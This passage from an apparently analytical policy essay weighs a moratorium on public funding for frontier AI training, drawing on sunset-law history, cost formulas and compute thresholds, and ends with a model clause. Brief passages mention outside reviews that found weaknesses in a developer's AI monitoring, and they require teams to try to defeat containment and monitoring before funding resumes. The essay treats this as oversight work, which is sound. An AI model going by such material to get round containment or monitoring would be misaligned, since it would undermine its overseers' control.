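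Published proposals already include many of the possible conditions. Belfield lists notice before a training run, protection against model theft, reports on how data centres are used, and the results of safety tests. He also suggests that developers might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear power plants. Amodei's November proposals for legislation include risk assessments before training, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A funder could put most of these conditions into a contract without waiting for a new law.

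Evidence from 2026 supports access for outside evaluators in particular. METR and Redwood found the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring because OpenAI gave them access. Their review did not verify that OpenAI had fixed the problems, but a grant agreement could also require that verification.

It is much harder to require proof that a system is safe. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. OpenAI suggests basing capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but it depends on the test text and can be misleading if the model saw that text in training. It also measures only ability, so it can't establish that a system is under control, as a safety condition must.

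A funder that demanded proof of control today would either accept poor evidence or reject every applicant, which would be an undeclared moratorium. It is better to require precautions that an inspector can check now, and to state openly that the government will not fund training runs above a certain size until better tests exist.

Under OpenAI's proposed federal law, companies could release a model if the government evaluator missed its deadline, and the evaluator could never block a release. A funder should instead pay nothing until the evaluation is complete. This gives the developer a reason to cooperate, although an understaffed evaluator could then delay a harmless project for months.

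If a government expects to fund frontier training eventually, attaching conditions to the funding is probably a better response to the safety argument than halting it completely. But conditions do not address the complicity argument, and they still leave the state with a stake in the projects it supports, which is the best indirect reason not to fund them.

### Reserving a share for safety research

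Reserving a share of public compute for safety research is simpler. If public bodies bought 34% of the hours at a medium-sized gigafactory with 75,000 chips and set aside a fifth of those hours for independent safety research, researchers would have the equivalent of about 5,100 chips running all year (75,000 × 0.34 × 0.2). That is nearly as many chips as in Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI machine.

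To study the most capable systems, researchers would need access to the models as well as chips, and companies control that access. Without it, a large reserved share of the public machine might mostly support work on smaller or older models. That work can still be useful, but the reservation would achieve more if developers had to open their models to the same researchers as a condition of using the machine.

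The boundary of safety research is also hard to enforce. Training on human feedback began partly as a way to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and it later helped make language models commercially successful. A company could honestly describe similar work as safety research today. Reviewers might prioritise projects that test for dangerous behaviour, improve monitoring or check developers' claims, since these add less to what the systems can do. They should also publish the results so that outsiders can judge whether the work was correctly labelled as safety research.

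Setting aside a percentage of a growing AI budget for safety research may not reduce the risk. If a government spends ten times as much on frontier training and keeps a fifth of the total for safety, funding for both grows tenfold, but the new systems could still become dangerous faster than the research can make them safe. A fixed sum for safety research, paid whether or not any frontier run goes ahead, would let the research continue during a moratorium, when a percentage of a halted programme's budget would provide no money.

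## How to write the expiry and review conditions

A moratorium on public funding needs rules for when it ends, who reviews it and what happens if nobody acts in time. Earlier halts and current proposals have handled these questions very differently.

| Measure | Planned length | Actual length | What ends it | Default on deadlock | Reviewing body | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal research moratorium (US, 1974) | Under 7 months | Just over 10 months | A commission's report | Continues | National commission | Research meant to save the fetus |
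| Rule on IVF funding (US, 1975) | None | Nearly 18 years | A board reviews each project | No funding | Ethics board, defunct from 1980 | None beyond reviewed projects |
| Embryo research rider (US, 1996) | One year at a time | Almost 31 years so far | Expiry of each spending law | Stopgap laws usually continue it | None | Work on existing stem cells, by interpretation |
| Ban on state taxes on internet access (US, 1998) | 3 years | Over 17 years, then permanent | A date | Lapses | Advisory commission | States that already had the tax |
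| Stem-cell funding pause (EU, 2002) | 15 months | 15 months | A date, or agreed rules | Lapsed | European Commission | Existing cell lines |
| Gain-of-function pause (US, 2014) | Under 12 months | 38 months | A new policy | Continues | Federal advisory board | Case by case |
| Gain-of-function suspension (US, 2025) | 120 days to write a policy | Almost 19 months by December 2026, if still in force | Agency guidance and a working review system | Continues | White House science office | Case by case |
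| Data-centre tax freeze (Arizona, 2026) | 3 years | Still running | A date | Lapses | None named | Centres that had already qualified |
| Data-centre construction bill (US, 2026) | None | Not enacted | New laws, one of which ends the halt | Continues | None named | Operation of existing centres |
| MIRI draft AI treaty (2025) | None | Not adopted | US–Chinese consensus | Continues | Conference every three years | Approved runs, such as safety tests |
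| Solar geoengineering agreement (proposed 2022) | None | Not adopted | Nothing specified | Continues | None named | General climate research |

The halts overran most when their end depended on officials agreeing on a new policy. The fetal research moratorium, whose end depended only on the delivery of a report, overran its planned length by about half. The EU pause had a fixed end date and ended on time.

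These are only a few cases, and the commission on fetal research had an easier job than the agencies that had to rewrite rules for dangerous pathogens. Governments that want a short halt are also more likely to give it a date. Still, officials have less reason to hurry when they can let a halt continue without anyone's approval.

An expiry date does not guarantee a review, however. Congress has renewed the embryo rider every year for three decades with no body to advise it on whether the rider still makes sense.

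### What temporary laws are good for

In *Temporary Legislation*, the standard legal analysis of expiry dates, Gersen (2007) argues that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in whether they continue by default. A legislature can repeal a permanent law or renew a temporary one, but passing a law takes so much work that the default matters a great deal.

Temporary laws are easier to pass because their opponents have less to lose. Suppose opponents lose *v* each year a law is in force, and they give each later year 10% less weight than the one before. Their total loss is v/(1 − 0.9), or 10*v*, under a permanent law, but v + 0.9v + 0.81v, or 2.71*v*, under a three-year law. Opponents of a short law also have little reason to spend money on repealing it in its second year, because they can oppose its renewal instead. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) observes that sunset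 clauses help controversial laws through parliament, especially in a crisis. The advantage disappears if opponents expect renewal to be automatic.

Gersen thinks temporary laws are most useful for newly recognised risks. People tend to overestimate a danger just after a vivid example of it, and an expiry date gives the fear time to fade before the legislature passes a permanent law. The July attack on Hugging Face was such an example. But, as Gersen acknowledges, people may also have underestimated the danger beforehand, so ignoring public alarm isn't necessarily wiser than acting on it.

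Legislators also know more when they decide a second time. This helps when the question is factual, such as whether developers can contain their agents. It helps much less when people disagree about values, which is one reason the yearly votes on embryo research settled so little. Lobbyists who have to return for a renewal also have more reason to tell the truth the first time.

Gersen's main caveat is that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The embryo rider supports her view. Gersen and Kysar disagree partly about how much work the reviewer does, because an expiry date alone gives lawmakers no new information.

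Expiry dates also create uncertainty for anyone planning around a law. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this can make the law more certain in the long run. That is a reasonable defence for a rule about AI, but it does not help a laboratory that has to decide this year whether to order a computer.

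### Fifty years of state sunset reviews

Many American states have tested sunset clauses. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, which would close certain agencies unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) reports that 36 states had such laws by 1982, but 12 of those states had stopped using them by 1990. The reasons included the cost of the reviews, heavy lobbying and disappointment that so few agencies closed.

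*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports the early results of sunset reviews. It was a survey for Common Cause, the campaign group that had promoted them. In about five years, states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies, closing almost one in five and changing one in three. A typical review took 500 staff hours.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) reports a lower figure. It examined 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014, and found that 104 boards or laws (21%) had ended. Ohio accounted for 79 of these because it reviews many small and temporary committees. Without Ohio, 25 out of 231 had ended, or about 11%. On this record, a review usually ends in renewal, though often with changes.

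Whether sunset reviews save money is disputed. The Texas sunset commission estimated that its reviews from 1982 to 2001 gained the state $719.9 million for $16.94 million spent, or about $42.50 for each dollar. A study for Nevada's legislature put the Texas return at $27 per dollar over a longer period. But South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that reviews cost much more than they brought in, according to the Center for Effective Government. A comparison of states, cited by Baugus and Bose, found no statistically significant difference in spending between those with sunset laws and those without.

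Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Ryan Quandt's summary of his research with Tanner Jones, makes a much bolder claim, estimating that adopting a sunset law raised a state's real income per person by about 27% within ten years. That is more than American incomes normally grow in a decade, so it is hard to believe that reviews of licensing boards caused it. The estimate also shrinks when Quandt and Jones exclude states without a good comparison. Their finding that the gains faded after about five years is more plausible, because the first reviews would find the most obvious waste and agencies would then learn how to survive later ones.

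Texas still uses sunset reviews. *There Goes the Sun* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) describes how the state's commission holds public hearings and makes recommendations, after which an agency closes unless legislators act. The commission reviewed 13 state bodies in the 2024 to 2025 cycle, and the legislature adopted many of its proposals. In a 1992 survey, states that were satisfied with their sunset laws tended to provide enough staff for thorough reviews and to care less about how many agencies they closed.

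Two of the problems Stephens found would probably affect a review of AI funding. Almost half the states lacked good measures of agency performance, and a third said they heard only from the professions the agencies regulated. A reviewer of frontier training would likewise depend on developers for most of its evidence, unless it could run its own tests.

### Renewal by habit, and a ban without an end

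In October 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years and set up a 19-member commission to recommend a lasting policy. Formal recommendations needed a two-thirds majority, and the main tax proposals did not get one. Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and several more times in spending laws, before making it permanent in February 2016 as part of a law on customs enforcement. In a 2003 speech that Gersen cites, a senator was already calling the ban a "supposedly temporary law".

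The ban lapsed in November 2003. Congress restored it 13 months later and backdated the renewal. A lapse therefore does not always force a decision, particularly when everyone expects the ban to return.

The repeated renewals do not prove that legislators failed to think about the policy, since they may have liked it. But they made it permanent in an unrelated law, 16 years after the only commission had reported. A moratorium on AI funding could also be extended out of habit. If an agency gives the money to other research for two years, the scientists who receive it will have good reason to ask for a third year.

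Supporters of a permanent ban can avoid this problem by saying that they want one. In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international agreement against solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Under the agreement, governments would stop their funding agencies from supporting the technology's development. They would ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, promise not to use the technology and oppose it in international bodies. The proposal has no expiry date or lifting condition.

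Biermann and colleagues argue that no existing institution could control solar geoengineering fairly, and that hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Laboratory results would not answer either objection, so there was little point in setting a deadline for scientists to report. However, governments could create a fairer institution, and a review clause would have allowed for that. The ban on public funding also makes it harder for public researchers to study the technology's dangers, while private investors can continue wherever outdoor tests remain legal. Most objections to frontier AI training depend more on evidence, which is a good reason to give a moratorium on funding it an expiry date and to exempt safety research.

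### Choosing the default

If the legislature has not decided by the expiry date, the moratorium can continue or lapse. Either could be a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the danger remains at expiry, *H* the harm of wrongly letting the moratorium lapse, and *B* the benefit lost by wrongly continuing it. The expected cost of lapsing is pH and the expected cost of continuing is (1 − p)B, so continuing is better when:

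pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(H + B)

With H = 10 and B = 2, continuing is better when p is above 2/12, or 1/6. At p = 30%, for example, the expected loss is 3 from lapsing and 1.4 from continuing. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so the units can be anything.

| Invented view | H | B | Continue if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money adds substantially to a grave danger | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| The danger is grave, but the halt also blocks valuable science | 10 | 10 | 50% |
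| Private money would replace nearly all the public money | 1 | 2 | 67% |

H is easy to exaggerate. It should include only the harm that public funding would add, such as harm from an extra training run or from a government's reluctance to regulate its own investment. Someone who includes all the harm from an AI catastrophe in H will always choose to continue the moratorium, even if companies would have trained the same model without the grant.

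Technical experts can estimate p, although they will disagree. They have no special authority to decide how much delayed medicine to accept for a given reduction in danger. The legislature should therefore set the ratio of H to B when it passes the moratorium, before anyone knows which side a deadlock will favour. The reviewer can then publish a range for p and show whether the answer changes within that range.

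The formula also leaves out strategy. Those who prefer the default have little reason to compromise, as the governments that wanted EU stem-cell funding found in 2003. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply without the temporary one. For a funding halt, that policy is whatever rule governs the money once the halt lapses.

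Drafters can therefore choose a fallback that is neither side's first choice. For example, once the moratorium lapsed, agencies could fund frontier training only if the developer accepted outside tests and inspections. Supporters of the halt would keep some protection, and anyone who wanted unrestricted funding would have to negotiate for it. The fallback also lowers H, the harm in the first row of the table. If the inspections prevented half of that harm, H would fall to 5, and continuing the halt would be better only when p exceeded 2/7, or about 29%.

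### How a compute threshold ages

Suppose a threshold equals the size of the largest training run on the day it takes effect. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, the largest run will be about 2.2 times the threshold (the square root of 5) after six months and 25 times the threshold after two years.

US export controls on supercomputers relied on a performance threshold that kept going out of date. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the government defined a supercomputer in 1991 as a machine capable of more than 195 million operations per second. It raised the export threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers improved, three times in 2000 alone, when the figure reached 85 billion. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that exceeded any limit, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

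At the same time, better algorithms make a fixed threshold too weak. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is Barnett's slowest rate, then after two years a run just below 10^26 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

These two changes call for opposite corrections. Over two years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 to keep up with the frontier, but fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering the same abilities, a 225-fold difference. If an updating rule only requires officials to keep the threshold "current", they won't know whether to raise or lower it.

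The moratorium's purpose determines how its compute limit should change over time. If legislators object to paying for the most advanced systems of the day, the limit should rise as those systems use more compute. If they fear what models above a certain ability might do, it should fall as algorithms improve, until tests show that models of that ability are controllable. Because the benefit argument is about cost, a spending limit might suit it better than a limit in FLOP.

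In Weil and colleagues' submission on California's AI policy, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo recommend stating the purpose in the law and limiting how far an official can move the threshold. They also suggest pairing compute with tests of what models can do. Before a training run, a funder could test the developer's previous model.

### A model clause

This draft is for a two-year moratorium based mainly on the safety and deliberation arguments. The dates and sums are illustrative.

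1. Purpose. The government will not help pay for frontier training until developers can show that they control the systems they train, or until the legislature has decided on what terms to pay for it.
2. Scope. From 1 July 2027, no public body may provide money, credit, land or computing time for a training run above the threshold. The whole run counts, whoever pays for each part, and a developer may not split it into stages to stay below the threshold. Anyone may still carry out such a run without public support. The rule does not cover general tax exemptions or ordinary purchases of AI services.
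3. Threshold. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Twice a year, or at once after a sudden advance, the technical reviewer may lower it to keep pace with better algorithms, by no more than half each time and never below 10^25.
4. Existing contracts. Public bodies honour contracts signed before 1 March 2027, the day the government published this bill, but may not enlarge or extend them. Any new subsidy for a data centre requires its operator to do no run above the threshold there during the moratorium and to open its job records to the reviewers.
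5. Carve-outs. A panel may exempt research on dangerous abilities, control and monitoring, and models built for one scientific field. It decides within 60 days and publishes its reasons. Testing or adapting a model that someone else has already trained is allowed if the new training stays below the threshold.
6. Reviewers. The national audit office follows the money, and the government's AI testing institute judges the technical evidence. The treasury pays them $40 million on the first day, for four years, and nobody may divert it. If a senior post is empty, the next most senior official acts.
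7. Published evidence. Every six months the reviewers report which projects the halt stopped, who paid for them instead, which exemptions the panel granted, and what tests and incidents show about developers' control. They publish a final report by 31 December 2028.
8. Lifting conditions. The institute may certify that a developer is fit to receive public money for runs up to ten times the threshold. Two independent teams must first have had full access to the developer's systems, tried to defeat its containment and monitoring, and verified that it fixed every serious flaw they found. The institute must also be able to inspect the run while it is under way.
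9. Early end. A certificate takes effect 60 days after publication, for that developer only, unless the legislature blocks it. The legislature may end the whole moratorium at any time.
10. Renewal. The moratorium ends on 30 June 2029. The legislature may renew it once, for up to a year, in a separate recorded vote after the final report.
11. Default. If the legislature does not renew the moratorium, public bodies may support runs above the threshold only where the developer accepts outside testing, inspection and incident reporting. If the final report is still missing on 30 June 2029, the moratorium continues until the report appears, but for no more than 90 days.

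The choice of reviewers follows Common Cause's 1976 advice to use existing bodies and strengthen them. A new commission would need appointments before it could begin. The $40 million would pay for 40 staff at $250,000 each a year through the halt, one renewal and a further year of reports. Paying it in advance matters because the government could otherwise end the review without announcing it, as it did when it diverted the ethics board's budget in 1980.

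Even a well-funded review can become a formality, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that American agencies often treat reviews of their own rules as one. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) therefore proposes that inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, examine the costs and benefits of major regulations after they take effect. The model clause gives the financial questions to an outside auditor for a similar reason.

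Ranchordás (2021) warns in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that poor design makes it harder to draw conclusions about cause and effect from experimental rules. To measure displacement, the auditor would need a baseline record of who was applying for frontier-scale support before July 2027, and would then have to find out whether those projects went ahead. Without that record, the final report could not show whether the halt had stopped any training or only changed who paid for it.

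The lifting conditions are stronger on verifiability than on accuracy, two of Finke's four criteria. A developer could pass every test and still train a dangerous model later, so the certificate allows only a tenfold increase and does not end the halt for everyone. Requiring an official certificate avoids arguments about whether the conditions have been met. According to *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, clauses offer the most legal certainty when their condition is an official legal act.

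Exemptions require independent review, as does the second tier of the 2026 pathogen policy. If the panel exempts nearly half the projects, as officials did during the 2014 pause, the reviewers should recommend a narrower rule.

Because a legislature cannot bind its successors, a later majority could get around the limit on renewals by passing a second moratorium or slipping an extension into a spending law. The limit would at least make supporters of an extension argue openly for a new law. In the United States, the power to block a certificate would raise another difficulty, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overrule an agency in this way only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

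### The clause on a calendar

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The government publishes the bill; later contracts get no protection |
| 1 July 2027 | The halt begins and the reviewers receive their money |
| 31 December 2027 | First report, with a plan for the final review |
| 30 June 2028 | Second report |
| 31 December 2028 | Final report |
| January to June 2029 | Hearings and a separate vote on renewal |
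| 30 June 2029 | The halt ends unless the legislature has renewed it |
| 30 June 2030 | Last possible day of a renewed halt |

The plan for the final review appears 18 months before expiry, the average lead time in the state reviews that Stephens surveyed. The contract cut-off comes before the halt because agencies and companies would otherwise have four months to sign as many contracts as they could.

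If algorithms improve threefold a year, the institute could lower the threshold to about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2027 and to 1.9 × 10^25 at the end of 2028. The European supercomputer JUPITER could complete a run at the 2028 threshold in a little over three weeks. More scientific projects would then need exemptions, which would add to the panel's workload while the reviewers were finishing their final report. This may be a reason to lower the threshold less than the formula implies.

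### When things go wrong

If the institute misses its deadline because developers refuse to let its teams in, the auditor can still publish its half of the evidence in December 2028. The institute then has another six months before the halt expires. If the institute's half is still missing at that point, the halt continues until 28 September 2029 at the latest, so anyone who delays the report to prolong the halt gains at most 90 days. An opponent of the halt who obstructs the report also gains little, because the conditions on funding apply after the halt ends.

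Suppose the report arrives on time but the two chambers disagree about renewal. The halt ends on 30 June and the conditional rule replaces it. A supporter who thinks frontier training is still too dangerous to fund will see this as a defeat, and if H is 10 and p is well above a third, she has a good case. But she will have known about the default for two years and can bargain over the conditions. If she thinks the state should never be complicit in this work, a temporary clause was the wrong instrument for her.

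Developers must be able to meet the conditions, or the fallback would become another halt. The opposite danger is that everything lapses together, including rules people still need. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Ollerenshaw, 2022) raised this concern about a British bill that set an automatic expiry date for much of the law inherited from the EU. The government later replaced that general deadline with a list of laws it wanted to repeal. Under the model clause, the duty to report continues for at least a year after the halt ends, so the legislature can see what happens when funding resumes.

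A sudden foreign advance is the hardest test of the clause. If a Chinese laboratory released a model in February 2028 that beat every American one and was trained with only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the institute could test it immediately, because the clause allows work on systems that others have trained. The institute could also lower the threshold at once to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, since a run half the permitted size would have produced a frontier model.

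If American companies fell behind during the moratorium, ministers would come under pressure to end it. But the companies would have been free to train throughout, so the moratorium is unlikely to be why they fell behind. A new public data centre would take well over a year to build and could not help before the moratorium was due to end. There would be more reason to reconsider if a large public machine already existed, particularly if companies were short of chips.

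The clause leaves that decision to the legislature and gives ministers no emergency power to fund a run themselves. Such a power makes sense for a vaccine that people need within weeks, but a frontier run takes months to prepare and carry out, which normally leaves time for a vote.
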